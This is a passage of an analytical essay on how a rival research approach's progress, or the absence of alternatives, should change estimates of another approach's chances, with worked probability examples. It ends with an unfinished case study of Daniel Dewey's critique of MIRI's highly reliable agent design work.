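In this example, A's progress doesn't help B. It is only a sign of something else that helps both, so it stops being informative once people can see that driver directly. If everybody already knows that computing has become much cheaper, B's probability is 0.5 whatever happens to A. A's progress is also evidence for B only if B can use the driver. Klinger and colleagues describe how graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, became important for deep learning. An approach whose calculations ran badly on those chips would have gained little from them, so deep learning's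 success would have been no reason to expect more of that approach.

Progress in one approach can also directly help its rivals. Deep learning's early successes attracted investment, which paid for more data and computing infrastructure. A rival method that can use the same data centres benefits from that success, at least if its developers can afford access.

The same news can therefore make one claim about B more likely and another less likely. Suppose, in the example, that a working B would reach the goal before A 80% of the time if A stagnated, but only 20% of the time if A progressed. Progress by A then lowers B's chance of reaching the goal first from 11% to 8%, even though it raises the chance that B works at all from 30% to 42%.

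### When a rival's success contradicts an assumption

Some approaches rest on opposite beliefs about a problem. If B's researchers believe that the problem can't be solved without a certain ingredient, and A solves it without that ingredient, then that belief was wrong.

The best-known argument of this kind in AI is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, reviews 70 years of AI research and finds a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. Eventually someone overtakes them with a general method, either search or learning, that relies on much more computation.

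Sutton's first case is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed the many researchers who had been trying to capture human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA, statistical methods beat methods with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. Researchers design their methods for the computers they have, but far more powerful ones become available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

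How much this counts against the knowledge-based approach depends on what its supporters believed. The 1997 match refuted any supporters who thought a computer could not play championship chess without human knowledge. It is compatible with the weaker view that human knowledge was a good way to improve a chess program, and Sutton himself accepts that building in knowledge always helps in the short term. His long-term objection is that such methods level off and then hinder further progress, which is a claim about their own record rather than about rival methods.

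A rival's success can sharply reduce the probability of an approach's guiding assumption but reduce the approach's own chance of working by much less. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 60% chance that strong play depends heavily on human knowledge, and a search program has a 5% chance of beating the champion if that is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If the program wins, the likelihood ratio is 1/8, and the probability of the assumption falls from 60% to 16%. Suppose also that the knowledge-based approach has a 60% chance of working if the assumption is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Its overall chance of working then falls only from 48% to 35%, because it could still work if the assumption is false.

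After the Kasparov match, researchers whose approach had lost said that "brute force" might have won this time, but that it was not a general strategy and not how people played chess. How people play is irrelevant if the goal is to win. But the claim that search would not generalise was a testable prediction, and the success of search and learning in Go was evidence against it.

Sutton's cases are not independent, since they all depended on cheaper computation. Each success after the first would have been less surprising to someone who knew in 1970 how cheap computation would become. Sutton also chose the cases himself, and he doesn't discuss any problem on which built-in knowledge did as well as methods that relied on computation.

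The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that the winning systems are full of human knowledge. People designed the structure of image-labelling neural networks so that the networks recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the training method, assemble the data sets and write the labels, which Brooks considers just as much a way of building in knowledge. He calls it "sleight of hand" to move the human work elsewhere and then claim that the machine did without it.

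If Brooks is right, the success of these systems is much weaker evidence against the belief that AI needs human knowledge, because someone who held that belief could have expected systems containing so much human knowledge to do well. Sutton had mentioned that modern vision networks keep some of this built-in structure. He and Brooks mostly agree about what the systems contain but disagree about how much it matters. Brooks's proposal to count everything that goes into each solution, including human ingenuity, is a sensible way to compare approaches, but there is no agreed way to measure ingenuity.

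Brooks also argued that computing power was growing more slowly and that the money and electricity required would make Sutton's methods impractical. This part of his case has held up less well, since six years later the economist Brad DeLong (2025) could still write in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* that general methods plus computation keep winning. DeLong asks how far the lesson extends. It holds for problems sufficiently like those that search and learning have already solved, but nobody has established how similar a problem must be. A critic who uses Sutton's essay against approach B should first explain why B's problem is similar enough to chess and speech recognition for the lesson to apply.

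A may also win by absorbing part of B. Klinger and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which combined deep learning with traditional tree search and defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. When approaches merge like this, people can argue for years about which one succeeded.

### The no-alternatives argument

Philosophers of physics have studied the reverse inference, from the absence of rivals to a theory's merits. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) ask why physicists sometimes trust a theory that they can't yet test. From the 1980s, for instance, particle physicists believed that only the Higgs mechanism could explain their data, so they were confident that the Large Hadron Collider would find evidence of it. They didn't particularly trust any one detailed version of the mechanism.

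Let T be the claim that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Let F be the fact that scientists have searched hard for an alternative and found none. The theory doesn't predict F, since it is about particles and not about physicists. Dawid and colleagues connect F to T through the unknown number of alternatives that would satisfy the same theoretical constraints and fit the existing data. They also allow for the difficulty of the problem, which includes the scientists' abilities and resources. They then make five assumptions:

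- If we already knew the number of alternatives, learning F would not change the probability of T.
- The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the problem.
- A larger number of alternatives never makes a fruitless search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- A larger number of alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is adequate.
- At least two different numbers of alternatives are possible, and the smaller makes T strictly more likely and, at some level of difficulty, F strictly more likely too.

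It follows that F raises the probability of T. To prove this, write *yᵢ* for the probability that there are *i* alternatives, *tᵢ* for the probability of T in that case, *dⱼ* for the probability that the difficulty is at level *j*, and *fᵢⱼ* for the probability of F given both. Then

$$P(T\text{ and }F)-P(T)P(F)=\frac12\sum_{i,k,j}d_j\,y_i\,y_k\,(t_i-t_k)(f_{ij}-f_{kj}).$$

Reducing the number of alternatives never lowers *t* or *f*. The two brackets therefore never have opposite signs, so no term is negative, and the last assumption ensures that at least one term is positive. The result also holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as that isn't certain.

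Suppose a theory has either no alternatives or four, with equal probability. The theory is adequate with probability 0.8 if it has none and 0.2 if it has four, so the initial probability that it is adequate is 0.50. If there are four alternatives, scientists have a 50% chance of finding at least one. If scientists don't find any, the probability that the theory is adequate rises to 0.60.

By conservation of expected evidence, if failing to find an alternative supports a theory, finding one must count against it. In this example, finding one lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.20. This seems to justify lowering our estimate of an approach's chances whenever a rival appears.

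The physicist Daniele Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, is unconvinced that the appearance of alternatives counts against a theory. After someone proposes an explanation for a new phenomenon, other physicists soon propose more. He sees no reason why the first explanation should become less credible before anyone has tested or even examined the later ones. To be consistent, he must also reject the argument that a lack of alternatives supports a theory, and he is willing to do so.

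A less drastic response is to change the prior. Oriti quotes the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that later turned out to fit their evidence equally well. Someone persuaded by that history might put the chance that no alternatives exist at only 2%. The theory's probability then starts at 0.212 and falls to 0.200 when an alternative is discovered. The rule still holds, but discovering an alternative should only slightly lower the confidence of people who already expected one.

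Dawid and colleagues concede that a fruitless search may show only that the problem is hard. In the example, suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 50% chance of finding one of the four alternatives, or hard, with a 5% chance. A fruitless search then raises the probability of the theory from 0.50 to 0.55 and the probability that the problem is hard from 0.50 to 0.57, so it supports the problem being hard slightly more than it supports the theory.

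Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, points out that the theorem guarantees some support but not a significant amount, and argues that the support is significant only if the priors are implausible. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary priors are reasonable in a field with a record of success. That seems fair, but then much of the support comes from the field's record. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) likewise treats the No Alternatives Argument as one of three arguments that have to support each other, and calls unconceived alternatives its obvious weakness.

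The assumption that difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives is unnecessary, since *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general theorem without it. A more basic objection comes from van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, who argues that the proof begs the question against empiricists because it can persuade only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without observations of the things it describes.

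Oriti's main objection is that "there is no alternative" is always a judgement, because somebody always has another idea. The claim means that scientists have compared the ideas and judged the others too undeveloped or too strange. Their reasons for that judgement are the real evidence, and the no-alternatives argument adds nothing to them. At worst, it amounts to believing a theory because most physicists currently do.

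The same objection applies to technologies. The claim that "A is the only serious option" usually reflects many earlier funding decisions. A critic who cites it against B should be able to say what those decisions were based on.

The analogy between theories and technologies also fails in a more important way. Theories that make different predictions can't all be right, so a larger number of alternatives leaves less probability for each. That is why Dawid and colleagues can assume that more alternatives never make a theory more likely to be adequate. Technologies don't exclude each other in this way, and petrol cars did not make electric cars impossible. If many routes lead to a goal, the goal may be easy, which would make B more likely to work. An easy goal acts like a common driver, and progress by A is some evidence that the goal is easy.

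The assumption is much more reasonable for the claim that B will succeed first, because only one approach can be first and each additional competitor lowers B's chances. Critics tend to use the no-alternatives argument both to predict which approach will succeed first and to judge whether an approach can work at all, but it applies fairly well only to the first question and badly to the second.

Even for theories, the argument is no reason to stop work on rivals, because failure to find alternatives is informative only if people have looked for them. *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (Dawid, 2020) argues that taking this kind of evidence seriously is a reason to pursue alternative programmes.

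### Diverted effort and double counting

Besides providing information about B, A's progress can change what happens to B, because researchers and funders respond to it. As Sutton writes, "Time spent on one is time not spent on the other."

Klinger and colleagues collect several economic models of this effect. In one by Daron Acemoglu, researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when everyone would benefit if some of them kept developing an alternative. In another, by Hopenhayn and Squintani, competition draws too many researchers into areas that seem lucrative and leaves other problems unexplored. Klinger and colleagues also sorted a large archive of AI papers by topic and found that the variety of topics had stagnated in the years before 2022. Research involving private companies was less varied than academic research and more influential. These findings are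 what one would expect if a successful approach were attracting most of the new effort. They don't prove that deep learning took people away from other methods, since variety can also stagnate because newcomers all choose the popular method.

Suppose A succeeds, half of B's researchers leave to work on it, and B then produces nothing for five years. A critic lists two facts against B, A's progress and B's stagnation, and multiplies their likelihood ratios as if they had nothing to do with each other. But A's progress is part of the reason for B's stagnation. If H is the claim that B can work, the correct calculation is

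$$\frac{P(\text{A progresses, B stagnates}\mid H)}{P(\text{A progresses, B stagnates}\mid \text{not }H)}=\frac{P(\text{A progresses}\mid H)}{P(\text{A progresses}\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(\text{B stagnates}\mid \text{A progresses},H)}{P(\text{B stagnates}\mid \text{A progresses},\text{not }H)}.$$

People get the last fraction wrong. It compares how likely B was to stagnate *given that A had progressed*, which may have changed B's staff and budget.

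This example applies the numbers from the first worked example to the claim that B can work. The prior is 0.30, and five years of stagnation with a full staff have a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Suppose A's progress takes away half of B's staff, and this lowers the chance of a result in those years from 60% to 30% if B can work, and from 20% to 10% if it can't. Stagnation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78. Suppose also that A's progress was equally likely whether or not B can work, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

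The joint likelihood ratio is 1 × 0.78, which lowers the probability that B can work from 0.30 to 0.25. A critic who forgets the lost staff uses 0.5 instead and arrives at 0.18. A critic who also treats A's progress as separate evidence against B, with another likelihood ratio of 0.5, arrives at 0.10. This last critic may defend the extra factor by pointing out that most approaches fail once a rival overtakes them. But most of those approaches also stagnated afterward, so their failure rate already includes the effect of stagnation, and the critic has counted it twice.

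A's progress makes B's stagnation weaker evidence against B if A took B's staff, but stronger evidence if it showed that conditions were good for both approaches. In the common-driver example, A's progress raised B's probability from 0.30 to 0.42 because it suggested that the driver was present. Suppose that if B works, it has a 60% chance of showing a result within five years with the driver present and a 10% chance with it absent, and that if B doesn't work, it never shows a result. If A has progressed, B's stagnation has a likelihood ratio of 0.42 and lowers B's probability to 0.23. If A had stagnated too, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.62, because a missing driver would have been a more plausible explanation for B's stagnation.

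Both can happen at once, and then facts about money and people matter more than the formula. If B stopped producing results before A began to succeed, diversion can't explain B's decline. If B's researchers left only after A's breakthrough, diversion may explain much of it. Oriti suggests comparing research programmes by their rate of progress, corrected for the time, people and funding they have used. By that measure, twenty researchers who reach two milestones are doing better than five hundred who reach ten. Like counting researcher-years, this comparison makes small groups look somewhat better than they are, but it is fairer than comparing totals.

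Even when a staff shortage explains an approach's lack of results, its chance of future results is still lower. In the race between A and B, if A's success halves B's yearly chance of a result, B's chance of producing one in the next 20 years falls from 32% to 20%.

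## Does conservation of expected evidence turn stagnation into a good sign?

Critics of an approach often make two complaints together: its rivals are advancing, and it is not. A defender who knows about conservation of expected evidence may suspect a cheat. Under that rule, nobody can consistently expect to lower their confidence in a claim whatever happens, yet the critic seems to find bad news for approach B everywhere. In numbered steps, the defence runs like this:

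1. The critic counts the rivals' progress as evidence against B.
2. The critic also counts B's stagnation as evidence against B.
3. By conservation of expected evidence, the evidence cannot all point one way.
4. Therefore, B's stagnation while its rivals progress should count as evidence for B.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published it in this form. It is partly right, because some critics would have dismissed B whatever happened, and that is a mistake. But (4) does not follow from the other three steps, and if (1) and (2) hold in their ordinary sense, (4) is false.

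In what follows, the claim is again that B will reach its goal by 2050, with a prior of 0.30.

### Two facts can both be bad news

Premise (3) is true of the possible outcomes of a single observation. If a doctor thinks a fever would make pneumonia more likely, she has to think a normal temperature would make it less likely. But a fever and a cough are separate observations, and the rules of probability allow both to be evidence of pneumonia.

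Like the cough and the fever, B's stagnation and its rivals' progress both happened, so they aren't alternatives to each other. The alternative to B's stagnation was progress by B, and the alternative to the rivals' progress was stagnation by the rivals. The critic's premises do imply that either alternative would have been evidence for B, and a defender is entitled to make the critic admit that.

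A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* puts the rule in a form that makes this easy to see:

$$0=\big[P(H\mid E)-P(H)\big]P(E)+\big[P(H\mid \text{not }E)-P(H)\big]P(\text{not }E).$$

Each bracket is a change in the probability of H, so if one is negative, the other must be positive. B's progress would have raised the probability of H, but someone who has just watched B stagnate for five years can't claim that increase.

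If B's stagnation is good news given that its rivals have progressed, then progress by B would have been bad news in the same circumstances. Few defenders believe that. Most would have seen a working prototype as good news, so they can't also see the lack of one as good news.

The California politician Earl Warren made this mistake in February 1942, when he testified at a congressional hearing about Japanese Americans. After a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren took the lack of sabotage as a sign that a hidden "fifth column" was waiting to act. Patheos' *Conceding a Point is Not a Slippery Slope* (2013) quotes a passage in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes called this "post-hoc fitting of evidence to hypothesis" and connected it with the internment that followed. Yudkowsky answers that anyone who counts the absence of sabotage as evidence for a fifth column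 must count sabotage as evidence against one.

### The lowest of the four posteriors

The critic's premises also support a stronger result. There are four possible outcomes: B and its rivals both progress, only B progresses, only the rivals progress, or neither does. For each outcome, let *r* be the posterior probability that B will succeed.

Suppose premise (1) holds whatever B does. Then the rivals' progress lowers B's chances both when B progresses and when it stagnates:

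$$r_{\text{both}}<r_{\text{only B}}\quad\text{and}\quad r_{\text{only rivals}}<r_{\text{neither}}.$$

Suppose premise (2) also holds whatever the rivals do, so that B's stagnation always lowers its chances:

$$r_{\text{only rivals}}<r_{\text{both}}\quad\text{and}\quad r_{\text{neither}}<r_{\text{only B}}.$$

The posterior for "only the rivals progress" is therefore lower than those for "both" and "neither". The posterior for "only B" is higher than the one for "both", so "only the rivals progress" has the lowest posterior of the four.

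By conservation of expected evidence, the prior is a weighted average of these four posteriors. Under the critic's first two premises, the posterior is lowest when B stagnates and its rivals progress. The lowest posterior can't exceed the average, so this outcome can't raise B above its prior, and it must lower B if any of the other outcomes was possible. The defender brought in the rule to show that this outcome favours B, but with the critic's premises it implies the opposite.

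Here is an invented case that satisfies both premises:

| Outcome | Probability if B will succeed | Probability if it will not | Overall probability | Posterior that B will succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both progress | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.146 | 0.62 |
| Only B progresses | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.104 | 0.87 |
| Only the rivals progress | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| Neither progresses | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.270 | 0.22 |

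The likelihood ratio for "only the rivals progress" is 0.20 / 0.60, or one third, which lowers the odds of B's success from 3:7 to 1:7 and its probability from 0.30 to 0.125.

The critic who holds these opinions is consistent. Before the five years begin, the chance that both B and its rivals progress adds 4.6 percentage points to the expected rise, and the chance that only B progresses adds 5.9. The chance that only the rivals progress adds 8.4 points to the expected fall, and the chance that neither does adds 2.1. The expected rise and the expected fall are both 10.5 points. The critic sees a 75% chance of ending up more pessimistic, but a rise would be larger than a fall.

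A critic can reach the same conclusion more quickly by taking the news one item at a time. On hearing that the rivals have progressed, the critic lowers the probability of B's success from 0.30 to 0.24. On then hearing that B has stagnated, they lower it again to 0.125, so the two items together can't raise it.

The second fall may be small if the rivals hired away B's staff. But this kind of explanation can only shrink the fall towards zero, and turning it into a rise would require something else.

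### If the premises hold only on average

A determined defender could reply that the proof assumes too much. Perhaps the rivals' progress is bad for B *on average*, and so is B's stagnation, but the two together are good. That is mathematically possible. Imagine a thousand approaches with these records:

| Outcome | Approaches | Later succeed | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both progress | 300 | 50 | 0.17 |
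| Only B progresses | 200 | 130 | 0.65 |
| Only the rivals progress | 200 | 70 | 0.35 |
| Neither progresses | 300 | 50 | 0.17 |

Overall, 30% of the approaches succeed. The success rate is only 24% among the 500 whose rivals progressed, and also 24% among the 500 that stagnated, so either observation by itself is bad news. Yet 35% of the approaches that stagnated while their rivals progressed succeed, which is higher than the 30% prior.

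Anyone who relies on this exception also has to accept that, once the rivals are progressing, progress by B would be a bad sign. Among the approaches whose rivals progressed, those that also progressed had a lower success rate, 17%, than those that stagnated. Any version of the exception has this consequence, because the group's overall success rate is an average of the two. If the rivals' progress lowers the overall rate to 24%, and the stagnating approaches in that group are above 30%, the progressing ones must be below 24%.

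Someone might believe that a working product is a bad sign for an approach's future success. Perhaps groups that rush out a product to keep up with their rivals abandon the slower work that would have got them to the goal. But this claim would need evidence from similar approaches to be convincing, and anyone defending B this way would have to treat its next working product as a bad sign.

### A case in which B's chances rise

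The combination can count in B's favour for a more ordinary reason, which is that the critic is wrong about the rivals. In a second invented case, the prior is still 0.30:

| Outcome | Probability if B will succeed | Probability if it will not | Overall probability | Posterior that B will succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both progress | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Only B progresses | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
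| Only the rivals progress | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Neither progresses | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

Now B's stagnation and its rivals' progress together raise its chances of success from 0.30 to 0.36. These numbers would make sense if the same factor, such as cheaper computing, drove all the approaches, because the rivals' progress would reveal that factor.

Premise (2) still holds in this case. If the rivals progress, B's chances are 0.36 if it stagnates and 0.63 if it doesn't. If the rivals don't progress, they are 0.08 and 0.30. Premise (1) no longer holds. The rivals' progress has a probability of 0.8 if B will succeed and 0.4 if it won't, so it doubles the odds and raises B's chances from 0.30 to 0.46. B's own stagnation then lowers them to 0.36, removing 10 of the 16 points that the rivals' progress added. The defender is right to be more hopeful than before, but only because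 of the rivals' progress.

The argument in numbered steps can't produce this result, because it starts from the critic's view of the rivals and relies on the rule to reach a favourable conclusion. A defender who wants to show that B's chances have risen should dispute premise (1) by explaining what the rivals' progress has revealed and how B can use it. If nobody can explain this, the first table is probably closer to the truth.

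If the claim is instead that B will reach the goal *before its rivals*, the rivals' progress is nearly always evidence against that claim, and the second table doesn't apply.

Premise (2) fails for some claims about B. In the waiting model with *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 5%, the chance that B's first practical result arrives in years 21 to 25 is about 4% at the start and 6% after twenty empty years. Stagnation is evidence for that claim because an early result would have made it false, just as four empty drawers make the fifth more promising. B's supporters would still much rather have had the early result.

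### Would anything have raised the critic's estimate?

The defender's argument is sound only as a complaint about the critic. Spee's witch-hunters went wrong by deciding beforehand to count every outcome as a sign of guilt, and a critic of B may likewise have decided to count every outcome against B. We can check by asking what the critic would have concluded from each of the four outcomes.

Suppose the answers are these, from a critic who claims to have started at 0.30:

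| Outcome | What the critic would have concluded | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Both progress | B is only riding a general boom | 0.25 |
| Only B progresses | The result is a toy that nobody else can use | 0.28 |
| Only the rivals progress | B has fallen behind | 0.12 |
| Neither progresses | The goal is too hard for anyone | 0.20 |

Any one of these conclusions might be reasonable, but together they are inconsistent with the critic's prior of 0.30, because a weighted average of numbers between 0.12 and 0.28 can't equal 0.30.

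Showing that the critic's prior and posteriors are inconsistent helps the defender less than it may seem. The critic could fix the inconsistency by raising some of the posteriors, but could also fix it by lowering the prior. If the four outcomes are as probable as in the first table, these posteriors average about 0.18. The critic could therefore admit to having thought from the start that B was unlikely to succeed, lower the prior to that average, and keep the posterior of 0.12.

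*Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"*, a LessWrong post, works through the second kind of repair. It discusses Yudkowsky's remark about forecasts that compare the computing needs of human brains with those of future AI. He wrote that learning almost any specific fact about how each uses computation would make the comparison look worse, and that people should allow for this before they learn the facts. The post's author first suspected that this broke conservation of expected evidence, a rule Yudkowsky himself had named, but decided on reflection that it applied the rule. If almost anything people could learn would move their estimate in one direction, the estimate is wrong and they should move it now.

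As a comment under the post points out, the "almost" needs care, because a few rare outcomes can balance all the others, as they do in long-shot research. A critic can therefore become more pessimistic most of the time and still satisfy conservation of expected evidence. But at least one possible outcome would have to raise their estimate, and the less likely that outcome is, the larger the increase would have to be.

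Defenders can fail the test too. Another comment on the same post gives project planning as an example. People would expect a project to take longer after any particular setback, and they would admit that some setback is likely, yet they announce a completion date that assumes none. If a research group promises a practical result in five years but expects to have to explain a delay, it should have promised a later date.

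A defender also shouldn't replace the test with a general suspicion of critics. Demski argues in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* that one has to apply the rule to the details of a person's reasoning. Putting that reasoning into a broad category such as "pessimism about new ideas" discards the information that would show whether the critic has a point. Even if people who write off unproductive approaches are usually just following fashion, a critic who has read B's papers and counted its failed prototypes has given reasons that the defender can check.

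### Recording predictions in advance

The test is hard to apply afterwards. The history of B contains only one of the four outcomes, so the critic has had to react to only one. If asked whether progress by B would have impressed them, they can say yes without their answer being tested. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the witch trials. A listener at any single trial would have heard only one of the accusers' inferences, but Spee knew of many trials and so could see the pattern. Yudkowsky adds that this is why scientists write down their experimental predictions in advance.

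Both remedies carry over to technology. The first is to look at how a critic has judged many approaches, including some that progressed. A critic whose opinions match the first table expects to raise their estimate a quarter of the time. If they have lowered their estimates for twenty unrelated approaches in a row, something is probably wrong, because the chance of that is about 0.3%. For a critic who expects visible progress only 3% of the time, the chance is about 54%, so the same record wouldn't suggest a problem. The calculation assumes that the estimates change independently, which is often untrue for approaches in the same field.

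The second remedy is for the critic and the defender each to write down in advance a probability for every outcome, first assuming that B will succeed and then assuming that it won't. They also have to agree on what counts as progress. Otherwise the critic can reclassify the outcome from "both progress" to "only the rivals progress" by calling B's best result a toy. Some critics volunteer what would change their minds, as Daniel Dewey did in the dispute over highly reliable agent design.

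A written record also guards against hindsight. After an event, people tend to feel that their own view had led them to expect it. In the first table, the probability that only the rivals progress is 0.60 if B will fail and 0.20 if it will succeed. Years later, people who have learned nothing new about B may misremember these numbers. A critic may remember the 0.60 as 0.90 and conclude that B's chance of success is 0.09 instead of 0.125. A defender may remember the 0.20 as 0.50, on the grounds that everybody knew B would be slow, and arrive at 0.26.

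The defender's change of memory has a cost that is easy to overlook. The four probabilities that assume B will succeed must add up to 1. If stagnation alongside progressing rivals now gets 0.50 of that, the other three outcomes have to share 0.50 instead of 0.80. Cutting each of them in proportion changes their posteriors:

| Outcome | Posterior as first written down | Posterior after the excuse |
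|---|---|---|
| Both progress | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Only B progresses | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Only the rivals progress | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| Neither progresses | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The more strongly a defender claims that a workable B would look stagnant at this stage, the less progress by B would have counted in its favor. Yudkowsky calls this a "zero-sum game", and it is why an excuse made in advance should count for more than the same excuse made later. Someone who says beforehand that B will probably show nothing for ten years gives up some of the credit they could have claimed for an early success, while someone who says it afterwards gives up nothing, because they already know there was no early success. Even the generous excuse in this table leaves B's probability at 0.26, still below its prior.

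### Bad arguments as evidence

A related inference is valid, though it sounds just as suspicious. It came up in a forum debate on nanotechnology, in response to a post arguing that life has already explored the possibilities so thoroughly that radically new designs are unlikely to work. One commenter thought the post's reasons were weak, noting that scientists have added extra base pairs to DNA, which evolution never did, and the resulting organisms work fine. The commenter claimed that, by conservation of expected evidence, an unusually bad argument against a position is evidence for that position. If nanotechnology were impossible, somebody would probably have found a better argument that it is.

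*Updating on Bad Arguments* illustrates the reasoning with another example. The author thinks there is only a 10% chance that the last common ancestor of octopuses and cuttlefish was intelligent. A sensible friend, Richard, disagrees, and the author thinks he may well have a good argument, but the argument Richard gives is irrelevant. The author's estimate should then fall below 10%, because a good argument would have raised it, so the lack of one has to lower it. Most people would say the estimate should stay at 10%, since someone can offer a bad argument for anything, including the truth. The estimate should fall further if Richard is the world expert on the subject than if he is a layman who argues badly.

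The commenter on nanotechnology applied this reasoning in reverse, to a bad argument *against* a view. Unlike the argument about stagnation, the commenter's version applies the rule to real alternatives, because the argument against nanotechnology could have been strong or weak. A strong one would have counted against nanotechnology, so a weak one must count in its favour.

How much a weak argument against B raises its chances depends on who makes the argument. Suppose B again has a prior of 0.30, and an expert who has studied it closely would have a 50% chance of producing a strong argument against it if it will fail, and a 10% chance if it will succeed. If the expert produces only a weak argument, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, and B's chances rise to 0.44. For a passer-by on a forum, the two figures might be 6% and 2%, so a weak argument would raise B's chances only to 0.31.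 The commenter's inference was therefore sound in principle, but it matters much only if the post's author was likely to find a strong argument if one existed.

Econlib recommends comparing the case someone makes with the case one expected from them. If a brilliant friend defends an absurd view, their belief is some evidence for it, and their arguments should add to that evidence only if they are better than one would expect from someone so brilliant. Likewise, an eminent scientist's low opinion of B is a reason for doubt, and a mediocre argument from the scientist removes some, but perhaps not all, of that doubt. When people select evidence to suit a conclusion, Demski similarly advises estimating how convincing their case would look after that selection, then responding to the difference between that estimate and their actual case.

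Because readers have different expectations, the same argument can shift their beliefs in opposite directions. Another participant in the nanotechnology debate also thought the post fell short of proof, but could imagine coming to trust Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of molecular nanotechnology, less. This reader also acknowledged that the post's author might know more than the post contained.

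That last possibility is the main weakness of the inference. *bad arguments as evidence*, a short LessWrong essay, describes a hypothetical world in which many people have personally seen God but expect ridicule for saying so. They talk about the evolution of the eye instead because it sounds more respectable. A listener who hears only these poor arguments misses the important evidence that so many people have had the experience. The essay recommends asking people how they came to hold their view.

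A former member of B's team may cite its lack of applications because that sounds objective. The real reason for their pessimism could be six years of watching experiments fail in ways that were never published. In that case, anyone who treats the weak public argument as good news for B would become more optimistic when they should become less so. Demski likewise thinks that people can have good reasons they can't put into words, though he doesn't think everyone who claims to have such reasons should be believed.

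B's stagnation is evidence against it even if the critic from the beginning of the section exaggerates how strong that evidence is. If five years without results have a likelihood ratio of 0.5, they halve the odds of success, whatever the critic concludes from them. A defender of B could apply the reasoning above to the critic's exaggeration, treating it as a bad argument against B and so perhaps a small point in B's favour, but the stagnation would still count against B.

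## A worked dispute over missing applications: highly reliable agent design

Highly reliable agent design, or HRAD, was a line of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky works. It sought a complete, principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, leaving efficiency aside. One topic was logical uncertainty. Someone who hasn't computed a distant digit of π should be as confident that it is a 5 as that it is a 3, but standard probability theory requires certainty about anything that follows from what they already accept. MIRI also studied how an agent should decide when others can predict its choices, and how it can trust a more powerful successor it can't simulate.

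The most careful criticism of HRAD is Dewey (2017), *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. Daniel Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, and he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for HRAD. In the version he found most convincing, people may be unable to intervene once an AI system is capable enough, and developers who lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes in designing it. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic, so developers should understand how it should reason before they build it.

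Dewey agreed that the existing formal theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he doubted that HRAD would supply the missing understanding, because it had no applications, few AI researchers supported it, and a rival approach looked better.

### What the percentages refer to

Dewey gave four rough credences in his argument, each about a different claim. An "aligned" system here is one that pursues what its designers intend.

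| Credence | Claim | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| "25%?" (in a heading) | HRAD will be applicable to advanced AI systems | None stated |
| About 20% | HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI around the time advanced AI becomes possible | HRAD reaches a high level of maturity, and researchers do relatively little other alignment work |
| About 10% | HRAD would be very helpful in the same way | HRAD reaches a high level of maturity, and researchers do a reasonable amount of other alignment work |
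| "75%?" (in a heading) | Other research, especially "learning to reason from humans", looks more promising than HRAD | None stated |

He reached 20% after considering the missing applications and lack of advocates, and 10% after also comparing the approach with its rival. He said the 10% figure was the one that mattered for decisions. He also warned that parts of his assessment were very likely miscalibrated, though he didn't know which.

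None of these is the probability that HRAD will succeed. The 20% and 10% figures both assume that somebody finishes the research. If HRAD has only an even chance of reaching maturity, 10% becomes 5%.

The fall from 20% to 10% also doesn't reflect new evidence, because Dewey changed the condition from a world with little other alignment research to a world with a reasonable amount of it. He argued that if the rival approach worked, there would be less left for HRAD to do, not that HRAD was less likely to work because its rival looked good. This is a sound inference about which approach people will end up needing, but it implies nothing about whether HRAD's theories are any good.

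The figures are reasonably consistent. If HRAD would help only where the rival fell short, halving the credence implies that the rival would fall short in about half the cases where HRAD could have helped. Someone 75% confident that the rival would work would expect it to fall short less often, but the 75% is confidence that the rival is the more promising approach. Dewey also allowed that parts of HRAD might be necessary to make the rival reliable, in which case HRAD would be useful even if the rival succeeded.

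### Should a workable HRAD have had applications by 2017?

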